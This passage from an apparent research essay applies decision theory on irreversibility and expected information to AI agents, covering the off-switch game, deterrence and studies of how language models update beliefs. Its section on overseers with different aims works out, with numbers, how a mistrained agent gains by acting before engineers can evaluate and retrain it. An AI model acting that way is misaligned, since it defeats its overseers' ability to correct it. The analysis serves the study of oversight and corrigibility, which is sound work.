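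The method also applies when caution means building a safeguard. Suppose the agent can build a recovery tool today that protects a share a of the records it later exposes to a risky process. Exposing b records is worth b − b²/2, and an accident destroys the unprotected ones. The probability of an accident is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. If no evaluation is coming, an agent with no tool will expose 0.6, and the expected value of protection is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per unit of a. If a perfect evaluation is coming, the agent will expose only 0.2 when the process is dangerous, and protection is worth half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. An agent that expects the evaluation therefore has less reason to build the tool. With other benefit functions, expecting the evaluation can leave that reason unchanged or strengthen it. Salanié and Treich find that the direction depends on the same comparison of P with 2A,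 applied to the benefit of exposing records.

### Caution that cannot be undone

Restraint may itself permanently use up resources or lose opportunities. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compares two kinds of irreversibility. A society may want to emit less today in case the damage from emissions proves severe and permanent. It may also want to spend less on pollution control, because it cannot recover the money if the damage proves slight. The prospect of better information strengthens both reasons, which call for opposite policies.

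A refusal that an AI agent cannot later reverse is the counterpart of the wasted equipment. Suppose a customer offers a two-week job that the agent must accept today or lose. The job is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The first week's work is worth 1 if the job is harmless and −3 if it is harmful, and the second week's is worth 4 or −12. The agent can stop after the first week. With no evaluation coming, the best it could do after accepting is to stop at that point, for an expected value of −1, so it should refuse.

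If an evaluation that is right 90 percent of the time will arrive between the two weeks, the agent can continue only after a good result. The second week is then worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12) = 1.2 on average, and accepting is worth 0.2. A perfect evaluation raises the value of accepting to 1. The agent should accept whenever the evaluation is right more than 87.5 percent of the time.

This is Epstein's all-or-nothing argument with the roles reversed. Here, refusing leaves nothing to decide later, so better information can move the agent only from refusing to accepting. The more harmful choice does not always rule out the other, so one must find out which choice does before applying the argument.

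Kolstad says his analysis separates risk aversion from the irreversibility effect. Salanié and Treich agree that option value exists without risk aversion, as in the land problem, but object to the inference that risk aversion does not change the effect of information. In the simulation with an accumulating stock, changing γ from 0.5 to 2 reverses the response to a 70 percent signal, with or without the constraint.

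In a later review, *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, Lange and Treich (2008) conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for raising or cutting emissions today, and that the costs and benefits over time must be studied case by case. Gollier and Treich (2012), in another review, *Option Value and Precaution*, likewise find that the flexibility argument for precaution has a weak economic basis once one includes other effects, such as the wish to transfer more wealth to a more uncertain future.

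### Experiments with people

Laboratory tests have focused on irreversible choices, where the prediction is clearer. In the experiment that supported Henry's prediction, Rauchs and Willinger presented the first choice to students as a portfolio decision and the second as an investment decision. They also studied the students' attitudes to risk.

In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) tested the same prediction without making specific assumptions about how people decide. The results again supported it, and they suggest that the irreversibility effect is compatible with behavior that does not maximize expected utility. An agent might therefore respond to the prospect of new information as predicted without satisfying the assumptions economists used to derive the prediction. The response is thus weak evidence that the agent satisfies them.

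People may wait longer when waiting is more valuable, but still not long enough. In *Learning to wait* (2009), subjects decided when to pay a fixed cost for an investment whose value fluctuated at random. The best policy is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain premium, which the experimenters varied. Subjects invested close to the optimal value when the best premium was low, but too early when it was medium or high. They did wait for higher values when the best premium was higher, and by the last block of 20 periods their choices had moved toward the optimum.

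That experiment uses a fluctuating value rather than a signal about a hidden danger, so it tests whether people understand the value of waiting, not how they respond to better information. It does suggest that people who would learn to wait after many rounds may invest too early when they face the decision only once.

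## When the agent affects the evaluation or someone else acts on its result

So far we have assumed that the agent's actions don't affect the evaluation and that the agent decides how to use the result. Safety evaluations often violate both assumptions. How much the engineers can learn about a storage format may depend on how many records the agent has already converted, and the engineers usually decide what to do with the result. Either difference can reverse the theorem's prediction.

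### When acting produces the information

Let V(a, m) be the expected utility of an agent that converts a share a of the archive today and then makes the best use of the evaluation that the engineers can carry out when a share m has been converted. In Epstein's problem, m is a constant. If the evaluation depends on the agent's own action, m equals a, and the agent maximizes V(a, a). The slope of this objective is

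Vₐ(a, a) + Vₘ(a, a).

Epstein's theorem concerns Vₐ, the effect of going slightly further when the signal stays the same. The extra term, Vₘ, is the value of the information that going further produces. If a higher a makes the signal more informative in Blackwell's sense, Vₘ cannot be negative, because the later value function J is convex in beliefs, so Vₘ is a reason to go further. If a higher a destroys evidence, Vₘ is zero or negative and favors caution.

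Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a chapter also called *Quasi-Option Value*, gives the example of a wilderness that may contain oil, where learning more about the oil requires some development. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, make a point that applies here. If only development can produce the information, a planner should develop at least a small part of the land now, even if the planner would otherwise preserve all of it. Graham-Tomasi adds that in many other circumstances people learn more by conserving, which reinforces the irreversibility effect.

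The archive example shows why. As before, converting the whole archive now is worth 10 if the format is safe and −20 if it is unsafe, converting it next week is worth nine-tenths of those amounts, and the agent can convert any share for a proportional payoff. Suppose the engineers can test the format only on converted records, and that 1 percent of the archive is enough to determine whether the format is safe.

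If the prior probability that the format is unsafe is 0.5, an agent that cannot learn converts nothing, because converting everything has an expected value of −5. An agent that can learn converts 1 percent as a trial, which has an expected value of −0.05. It then converts the remaining 99 percent only if the format is safe, which adds an expected value of 0.5 × 0.99 × 9, or about 4.46. If the prior probability is 0.3, an agent that cannot learn converts everything today, for an expected value of 1. An agent that can learn still converts only 1 percent at first, for a total expected value of about 6.25.

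The prospect of learning therefore raises the present action from 0 to 1 percent in one case and lowers it from 100 to 1 percent in the other. In both cases it favors an experiment, and here the smallest experiment is as good as a large one.

However, larger acts are often more informative. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that cutting down a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, while clearing more of the forest reveals more. In their model, the probability of learning the truth before the second decision is q + λa, where q is the probability of learning it whatever one does, a is the share developed now, and λ measures how much development adds to this probability.

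To apply the model to the archive, suppose the format is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Leaving the whole archive unconverted this week reduces the payoff by x, and leaving a smaller share unconverted reduces it proportionally. If the format is unsafe, an archive that is never converted is worth 1 more than a converted one. If the format is safe, it is worth less, by an amount greater than 1. An agent that will learn nothing converts everything today, because it would convert everything next week anyway. Let q and λ each be 0.5 when the corresponding source of information is available. The best shares to convert today are as follows.

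| Cost of holding back, x | No information | Engineers' own tests only | Converted records only | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 90 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.3 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 60 percent |

When the loss from holding back is 0.2, the engineers' own tests are enough to make the agent wait. If converted records also provide information, the agent converts 40 percent of the archive, because each conversion improves the chance of finding out the truth. When the loss is 0.3, the engineers' tests alone are too likely to fail for waiting to be worthwhile. With the information from converted records as well, the truth is likely enough to emerge that the agent holds back 40 percent of the archive so that it can act on what it learns. Information that comes from acting can therefore make the agent either more or less cautious.

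De Lara and Gilotte's method, which treats the value of information as a function of the first decision, still applies here. Gilotte and De Lara's 2005 working paper explicitly includes active learning, in which the agent's actions affect what it learns. In this example, the value of the engineers' own tests, compared with no information, is 0.25 × (1 − a), which falls as the agent converts more. The value of information from converted records alone is 0.25 × a × (1 − a). This rises until the agent has converted half the archive and then falls, because the agent learns more by converting more records but has fewer left on which to use what it learns. With both sources, the value is 0.25 × (1 − a²), which falls throughout. The prospect of information from both sources can therefore never make this agent convert more than it would with no information, however much it loses by holding back.

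Attanasi and Montesano call the gain from the second source the testing value. It is 0.04 in both rows of the table. Their formula implies that the testing value rises with λ when the cost of holding back is low, although they write that it falls. At a cost of 0.2, it rises from about 0.011 to 0.04 as λ goes from 0.25 to 0.5. It cannot fall, because a higher λ gives the agent a better chance of learning the truth whatever share it converts.

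An action can also change the probability of harm itself, which economists call endogenous risk. In *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, Fisher and Narain (2003) study a planner who may learn more about climate damage when the risk of that damage depends on the stock of greenhouse gases. They find that this dependence raises the best present investment in cutting emissions. It gives the planner a reason for restraint even if nobody expects to learn anything. The archive agent would face this kind of risk if converting many records at once made corruption more likely, as opposed to easier to detect.

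### An overseer with the same aims

Now suppose the evaluation is independent of the agent's action, but the engineers receive the result and choose the later action b. Write b*(a, p) for their choice when the agent has taken action a and their beliefs are p. The agent's later value is now

K(a, p) = the expected value of U(a, b*(a, p), x) under p.

If the engineers have the agent's utility function and the same beliefs, they choose what the agent would have chosen. K then equals J, and everything in the earlier sections still holds. The agent that can convert any share of the archive should still convert 60 percent today with no evaluation coming and 40 percent with the 80 percent evaluation. It doesn't have to see the result, or even be running when it arrives, as long as somebody with the same aims will use the options the agent leaves open.

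The engineers must share the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. If they start with a much higher prior probability that the format is unsafe than the agent does, they may refuse to convert after a result that would have satisfied the agent, which is a mistake from the agent's point of view.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known model of an AI system that leaves a decision to a person, is a version of this problem. A robot has a plan worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the human, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it has only probabilities for U.

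A rational human lets the robot proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), while the best the robot can do without the human is the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. By waiting, the robot can learn from the human's decision whether the plan is good and act on that information.

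If the plan is to convert the archive, and U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, converting at once is worth 1 and waiting for the human is worth 7. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the human prevents.

If the robot acts at once, the human also has nothing left to decide, so this is Epstein's all-or-nothing case, with the human's knowledge as the signal. If the human becomes better informed and makes the best use of the information, the robot may switch from acting to waiting but never from waiting to acting.

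The argument has two weak points, which appear when the human can make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the right answer with probability r, whether the format is safe or unsafe. Waiting is then worth 7r − 6(1 − r), which exceeds 1 only if r is above 7/13, or about 54 percent. The required accuracy rises as the robot becomes more confident in its plan.

| Robot's probability that the format is unsafe | Value of converting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Accuracy above which waiting is better |
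|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 | 53.8 percent |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90.5 percent |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98.0 percent |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | None |

In the last row the robot is certain of U, so it can't learn anything from the human's answer. It loses nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational human, but any chance that the human will make a mistake makes waiting worse than not waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot has an incentive to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

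In the all-or-nothing archive example, an evaluation with accuracy below the same threshold of 7/13 was worth nothing, but waiting for a human with that accuracy has negative value. If r is 0.5, waiting is worth 0.5, half a unit less than converting at once. The agent could ignore a weak evaluation result, but the robot that waits must follow the human's answer. Information is guaranteed not to lower a person's or agent's utility only if that person or agent can ignore it.

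In the extreme case, the human's decision to switch the robot off doesn't depend on U at all. The robot's expected payoff is then a weighted average of the expected value of U and 0, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate a milder version with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do better than the toddler, who doesn't know at all.

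Their main model of error is less crude than a fixed accuracy. The human lets the plan proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. A higher β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

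S is the average rate at which the probability of permission rises with U, so it measures how much the human's decision depends on whether the plan is good. C is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the loss these interventions would cause if they were random. Waiting is therefore best when the robot is uncertain, its plan is not clearly good or bad, and the human's decisions depend strongly on U.

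Later papers examine the human's role more closely. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance sets U at the start of the game, and the robot cannot assume the human is rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate U before deciding whether to defer. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

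Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences, and find that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the true uncertainty. Making it less confident than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is greater when the robot has more plans to choose from. An agent that overstates its uncertainty is also no longer the Bayesian agent that Epstein's theorem assumes.

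The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive could change if the robot had another source. This follows from the value-of-information argument, since an answer is worth less to an agent that expects to learn the same thing elsewhere.

### An overseer with different aims

In the off-switch game, the robot's only goal is to serve the human. If the agent has a goal of its own, its later value function may not be convex. The function is usually convex because the agent picks its best option at every belief. When the engineers pick according to their own goals, the agent's payoff follows the line for the option they choose, which may be far below the highest line. The payoff can also drop suddenly at a belief where the engineers switch options.

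Suppose the engineers have mistakenly trained an agent to value converted records whether or not the format is safe. It can convert records today with a slow tool, which secures a payoff of 6, or wait until next week and use a faster tool for a payoff of 10. If it waits and the engineers correct it before then, by retraining it and cancelling the conversion, its payoff is 0.

Leaving the agent alone next week is worth 3 to the engineers if the format is safe and −2 if it is unsafe, while correcting the agent is worth 0. They therefore correct it only if they think the probability that the format is unsafe is above 0.6. Their prior is 0.5, so with no evaluation they leave the agent alone. With a perfect evaluation, they correct it whenever the format is unsafe, which has probability 0.5.

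| Accuracy of the evaluation | Probability of correction | Value of acting now | Value of holding back | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0 | 6 | 10 | Hold back |
| 55 percent | 0 | 6 | 10 | Hold back |
| 70 percent | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Act |
| 100 percent | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Act |

The prospect of an informative evaluation makes this agent bolder. If it holds back, its later value is 10 when the probability that the format is unsafe is at most 0.6, and 0 when the probability is higher. If J had this shape, it would not be convex. A perfect evaluation moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so the agent's average payoff after holding back falls from 10 to 5. The evaluation is therefore worth −5 if the agent holds back and 0 if it acts. As before, the agent's choice depends on which action makes information worth more, but here that leads it to act, because the evaluation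 lowers its payoff only if it holds back.

The second step of Epstein's all-or-nothing proof is that a better signal cannot lower the value of waiting. This step requires that whoever uses the signal share the agent's aims, so the proof fails when someone with different aims uses it.

An agent whose aims differ from the engineers' can still become more cautious when it expects an evaluation. Suppose the engineers are more worried about unsafe formats and correct the agent whenever the probability that the format is unsafe is above 0.4, and holding back is worth 14 to the agent if they leave it alone. With no evaluation, they are certain to correct it, so it acts and gets 6. With a perfect evaluation, holding back is worth 7, so it waits, because the evaluation gives it its only chance of being left alone. Predicting the effect of an evaluation therefore requires knowing what the overseers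 would do if they learned nothing.

In the example with the threshold of 0.6, the evaluation can also hurt the engineers who use it. Suppose records converted early with the slow tool reduce their payoff by 1 on average. With no evaluation, the agent holds back and the engineers get 0.5. If the agent still held back before a perfect evaluation, they would get 1.5. But it acts, so the engineers get −1 and the agent gets 6 instead of 10, which leaves both worse off than with no evaluation.

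### Deterrence

The engineers can make the agent hold back again by penalizing early conversion. With an expected penalty of 2, converting early is worth 4 to the agent and holding back is still worth 5, so the agent holds back and the engineers get the 1.5 that a perfect evaluation makes possible. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect. The engineers could create an expected penalty of 2 by imposing a loss of 5 with probability 0.4 on an agent that converts early.

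This is deterrence, not the precautionary effect. The agent holds back because acting has become less attractive, even though the information in the evaluation still gives it a reason to act. We can separate the effects of the penalty and the information by removing one at a time. If the engineers keep the penalty but use an evaluation that gives them no information about the format, they will never correct the agent. Holding back is then worth 10 and acting 4, so the agent favors restraint more strongly than before. If they keep the informative evaluation and drop the penalty, the agent acts. An agent showing the precautionary effect would lose its additional caution if the engineers removed the information, but keep it if they removed the penalty.

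The difference matters if the penalty later becomes smaller or less likely. With an expected penalty of 0.5, acting is worth 5.5 and the agent converts early, whereas an agent that shares the engineers' aims would keep waiting as long as the result was useful enough.

Reducing what the agent loses when it is corrected can also make it wait. If it kept a payoff of 3 after correction instead of 0, holding back before a perfect evaluation would be worth 6.5, and it would wait without any penalty. If it kept the full 10, it would be indifferent to correction, and the evaluation would not affect its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount a similar 2015 proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues, which adjusts an agent's utility function so that it is indifferent to being switched off. Such an agent has no reason to act before a correction or to seek one. The robot in the off-switch game, by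 contrast, seeks the human's decision because it expects that decision to be right.

### A successor that would choose differently

Correction often changes the agent instead of taking the decision away from it. A retrained successor may face next week's choice with new goals, so the present agent has to predict which of the options it leaves open the successor will choose. The formula for K covers this case if b* is the successor's choice.

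We can use the earlier archive example to work out how much disagreement it takes to undo the precautionary effect. The agent can convert any share of the archive, wants a final share of 1 − p, and gains 0.1 per unit from converting early. Suppose the engineers will retrain the agent before next week whether or not they run an evaluation. The retrained model will want a final share lower by d, but it cannot undo conversions.

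| How much lower the successor's preferred share is | Best share to convert today, no evaluation | Best share to convert today, 80 percent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percentage points | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percentage points | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 30 percentage points | 60 percent | 60 percent |

When the disagreement is small, the agent acts as though its successor shared its aims. After a good result, the successor will convert less than the present agent would like, but converting slightly more today doesn't change the final total, because the successor will still convert beyond today's amount. When d passes about 28 points, the best action jumps to 60 percent. The agent then converts so much today that its successor will convert nothing more after either result, so the evaluation has no effect on the present action. The precautionary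 effect can therefore persist despite some difference in aims, but it may disappear suddenly as the difference grows.

*Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) studies a planner that may later depart from its original plan. The planner uses a technology that may cause a catastrophe, which becomes more likely once total past use passes a tipping point. If the planner knows where the tipping point is, or finds out as soon as it has passed it, it sticks to its plan. If it never finds out whether it has passed the tipping point, it later wants to use the technology more than it had planned, because it now thinks its survival is less likely than the plan assumed and so gives less weight to the distant future.

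The paper defines a precautionary principle as a cap on an activity for a fixed period, and uses this conflict to explain why a society might write one into law. If restraint were the planner's best choice, as in the models of Epstein and of Gollier and colleagues, the planner would hold back without a law. A cap has a purpose only if the people who set it disagree with the choices they expect later decision makers to make. Martimort and Guillouet prove that an initial cap is best when the planner would otherwise start with a high level of activity and reduce it as total past activity grew. This can happen when the tipping point is unlikely to come early.

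The planner changes its mind because it departs from the Bayesian assumption, while its basic goals stay the same. At each date, it uses the original probability that the tipping point lies below the total reached so far, without treating its survival as evidence. Suppose that probability is 0.5, and that the planner had a 60 percent chance of surviving until now if it had passed the tipping point and a 90 percent chance if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has passed the point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4, so a planner that still uses 0.5 is too pessimistic. A planner that updated correctly would still find its original plan best. The paper notes that ordinary dynamic programming works again if the planner keeps track of a measure of survival along with the total.

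A model could face a similar conflict if it starts a new session without a record of what has happened since it made its plan. Retraining can go further and change what the model values. Retraining may also depend on the evaluation result, whereas the planner's change of mind comes from its growing total.

Martimort and Guillouet briefly consider successors with different preferences. A government that expects a more reckless one to follow might write limits into law, and they mention Austria's constitutional ban on nuclear energy as a possible case. They doubt that this explains precautionary laws in general, because by the same logic a reckless government would force a minimum level of risky activity on more prudent successors, and they know of no such laws. The agent that acts before correction is like the reckless government, because it expects a successor that will convert fewer records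 than the agent wants.

A cap also affects that agent differently from the planner. The planner gains because the cap restrains choices the planner would regret. If the engineers forbid any conversion until a perfect evaluation is complete, their payoff rises from −1 to 1.5, but the agent's falls from 6 to 5. The agent would not choose the cap, so the engineers would have to enforce it.

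## Whether trained AI agents meet the theorem's assumptions

Epstein's theorem assumes an agent that looks ahead, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, maximizes expected utility and knows which of its actions it cannot undo. Developers do not build these properties into a language model directly, so one has to measure how far training produces them. When an assumption fails, the precautionary effect may disappear, and the agent then acts the same way today whatever evaluation is coming. The effect may also reverse, and the agent then acts less cautiously today because an evaluation is coming. A reversal is worse for engineers who count on the evaluation to make the agent careful.

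### Looking ahead

An agent that gives later periods no weight acts the same whatever evaluation is coming, and so can an agent that gives them too little weight. For the agent that can convert any share of the archive, let w be the weight it puts on next week's losses relative to today's storage benefit. With no evaluation coming, the best share to convert today is 0.5 + 0.1/w. With the 80 percent evaluation coming, the best share is 0.2 + 0.2/w if w is at least 1/3, and the same as with no evaluation if w is lower.

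| Weight on next week's losses | Share converted today, no evaluation | Share converted today, 80 percent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.5 | 70 percent | 60 percent |
| 1/3 | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.25 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.2 or less | 100 percent | 100 percent |

An agent that gives next week a weight of 0.25 still cares about it, since it leaves a tenth of the archive alone. But it converts so much today that it will wish it had converted less after either result, so the result is of no use to it. Impatience cannot reverse the effect in this problem, because the marginal later value is concave and stays concave when multiplied by a positive weight.

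Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Many versions of it use a discount factor, which shrinks a reward by a fixed fraction for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 110 steps away has a weight of about 0.33. If the evaluation result arrived more than 110 steps later, it would not affect how much the archive agent converts today.

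The length of a training episode also matters. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the algorithm credits an action only with reward that arrives before the episode ends. Suppose each episode covers one working day and evaluation results take a week. Converting everything earns the storage benefit within the episode, while any damage appears afterward, so training favors converting everything, however good the evaluation is. If episodes last two weeks, attempts in which the agent holds back and then uses the result can earn more reward. Training therefore rewards keeping options open only if the information and the choice that uses it both fall within the period over which the algorithm credits reward. The trained model's behavior may also have other sources, since it may have learned from human writing that one waits for test results, or it may carry over a habit from short tasks in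 which results came quickly.

A language model runs in separate sessions, and the session that acts often never receives the evaluation's result. The session that converts records today, for example, may close before the evaluation is finished. That does not matter if a later session with the same aims receives the result and a record of what the first one did. If the result is not passed on, the evaluation gives the first session no reason to wait. And if each session is a separate training episode, the training algorithm never credits the first session with what the later one gains.

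Two sessions of one model may also disagree about the probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds, and checked the answers for contradictions. When each question was put in a separate chat, the models broke most of the consistency rules tested in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues recommend carrying an explicit record of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

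### Agents designed to keep options open

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed building the value of later options into an agent's reward by adding a bonus for remaining able to carry out future tasks. The bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid side effects even if its current task requires an irreversible action. But a fixed bonus like this makes the agent equally cautious whether or not it expects new information, so it does not produce a precautionary effect.

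Another approach is to penalize any large impact on the world. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) objected that such a penalty discourages whole plans. It argued that an agent should start on plans with a large impact, pause before any action that would destroy option value, and then get more information about what its designers want.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) built the prospect of learning into the agent's objective. In its model, the agent does not know its true reward function but learns it with probability p at each step. Until then, the best policy maximizes a mixture of two quantities. One is the average reward over all the functions that might be the true one. The other, called POWER, is how well the agent could do on average if it knew the true function, and it gets more weight as p increases.

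An agent with this objective would respond to the prospect of information, but it would become more cautious only if the cautious action left it with more POWER. In the storage license example, an agent that will learn for certain which format is safe gets 1 next week whether or not it has kept the old system, so POWER gives it no reason to renew the license.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier models plan to gather information. The models chose successive batches of experiments on seven datasets, including protein engineering and catalyst design. Those that reasoned before choosing mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning traces, but they mostly picked candidates close to those already tested, about which there was little left to learn. Their stated intention to explore did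 not correlate with two measures of actual exploration and had a weak positive correlation with a third. When the experimenters removed the record of earlier results from the prompt, the models explored again, which suggests that the record kept their choices close to known candidates. This is evidence about planning in general and only indirectly about waiting, because the models had to seek information out, whereas in Epstein's problem it arrives by itself.

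### What misreading the evidence does to the theorem

An agent that does not follow Bayes' rule may update its beliefs too little or too much. How this affects its present action depends on whether it foresees the error.

Suppose an agent updates its probabilities too little. In the all-or-nothing archive example, the prior probability that the format is unsafe is 0.3, and the agent should refuse to convert if this rises above 1/3. After a bad result from the 60 percent evaluation, a Bayesian agent raises the probability to about 0.39 and refuses. An agent that moves the logarithm of the odds only 35 percent as far reaches about 0.331 and still converts. If it foresees that the result won't change its decision, it has no reason to wait and converts today, so the precautionary effect seen in the Bayesian agent, which would wait, disappears.

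Overreacting to the evaluation can reverse the precautionary effect. Suppose the agent refuses after any bad result, however inaccurate the evaluation is. If the evaluation is right only 53 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 to this agent, compared with 0.9 if no evaluation is coming. Suppose also that staff overtime lowers the value of converting today from 1 to 0.85. The agent then waits if no evaluation is coming, but converts today if it expects the weak evaluation. This reversal again requires the agent to foresee its overreaction. An agent that wrongly expects to treat the result sensibly would still wait, and would then refuse in cases where it should have converted.

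### How models update

Researchers first tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when it learns nothing new. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models coin flips and had them generate more. Because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin, a Bayesian's average prediction after generating them must equal its prediction before. This is the martingale property, another form of the rule that posteriors average to the prior. Given 50 observed flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in some cases. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to a model's own successive answers.

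*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' beliefs drift predictably as they reason about forecasts, disputed opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated how strongly each answer expressed a belief at successive stages, and the study measured how well the initial belief predicted the change. For a Bayesian, the slope relating the change to the initial belief is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which models reasoned step by step, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step, on average, than one that starts at 0.2.

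Models seem to make the opposite error when new data arrive. Akke and colleagues found that all their models changed their beliefs more than the data justified, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals involved. Beliefs changed most after the first batch of results.

Random errors in measuring the initial belief make the measured slope more negative. An error that overstates the initial belief also understates the rise from it, so a rational agent can appear to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this bias and still found overreaction. The bias cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it would have lowered them.

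Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to predict text. For instance, they measured how a speaker's stated liking for "social observers" changed a model's odds that the speaker's favorite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They made 6,460 comparisons per model between such changes and those implied by the model's own probabilities. Larger models were more consistent, but all of them changed their odds too little. In the ten models the paper lists in detail, the log odds moved on average 0.30 to 0.48 times as far as they should have. The archive agent needs a ratio of about 0.38 to respond to a bad result from the 60 percent evaluation, so only some of these models would respond. The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues caution against extending the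 result to larger models or to ones with further training.

Models do much better when they can reason or run code. Filbry and colleagues gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein and six experiments, and stated all the relevant probabilities. Models that answered without reasoning gave the correct class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

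An easy test can make a model look more Bayesian than it is. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a Claude model stated posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But more than 95 percent of the likelihood ratios they gave were infinite. Evidence that strong makes any Bayesian certain, whatever its prior, so the result is weak evidence of how the models handle an evaluation that is 80 percent accurate.

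A reasoning model that knows an evaluation's accuracy and can run code can probably calculate the right posterior. An agent that reads an engineer's report with no stated accuracy in the middle of a long task is more like the models choosing experiments, so overreaction is the greater concern. These experiments show how models respond to evidence they have received. The reversal described above would also require the agent to predict its own response before the evidence arrived.

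### Stable preferences and attitudes to risk

Expected utility requires an agent's choices to fit a single utility function. It also requires the value of a gamble to be the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a utility function, and found that the fit improved as models became more capable. Part of the evidence, as Imran and colleagues summarize it, is that larger models were more decisive and violated transitivity less often. Transitivity is the rule that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

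However, a model's stated preferences may depend on how the question is asked. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which a user gives an instruction and an agent proposes an action. The model had to decide whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally also presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats. How often the model chose to act varied across formats by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. The main test used one format and ran each scenario five times. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in 52.6 to 93.6 percent of scenarios.

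This instability need not remove or reverse the precautionary effect, but it can hide or imitate it. If an experimenter adds a sentence about a coming evaluation and the model converts fewer records, the cause may be the change in wording rather than the expected evaluation. The experimenter would need to test several equivalent versions of each prompt to tell the difference.

Choices between outcomes that are certain also give no evidence about an agent's attitude to risk. If one utility function fits these choices, so does any other that ranks the outcomes in the same order, even if its risk aversion and prudence are very different. The choices therefore can't establish whether the agent meets the condition in the model of accumulating harm, where better information lowers the present action only if prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion.

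One would therefore have to offer the model gambles, such as an even chance of quadrupling its wealth or losing three-quarters of it. If its relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, it should accept this gamble when that risk aversion is below 1 and decline when it is above 1. When harm accumulates but the agent can later remove it, the effect of a better future evaluation also changes direction at 1. In that case, an agent that accepts the gamble should become more cautious before the evaluation, and one that declines should become bolder. This prediction depends on the assumed form of the utility function, and answers that change with the order of the options don't reveal an attitude to risk.

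### Agents that would refuse free information

An expected-utility maximizer never loses by free information that it can ignore, but an agent that evaluates gambles differently may prefer not to know.

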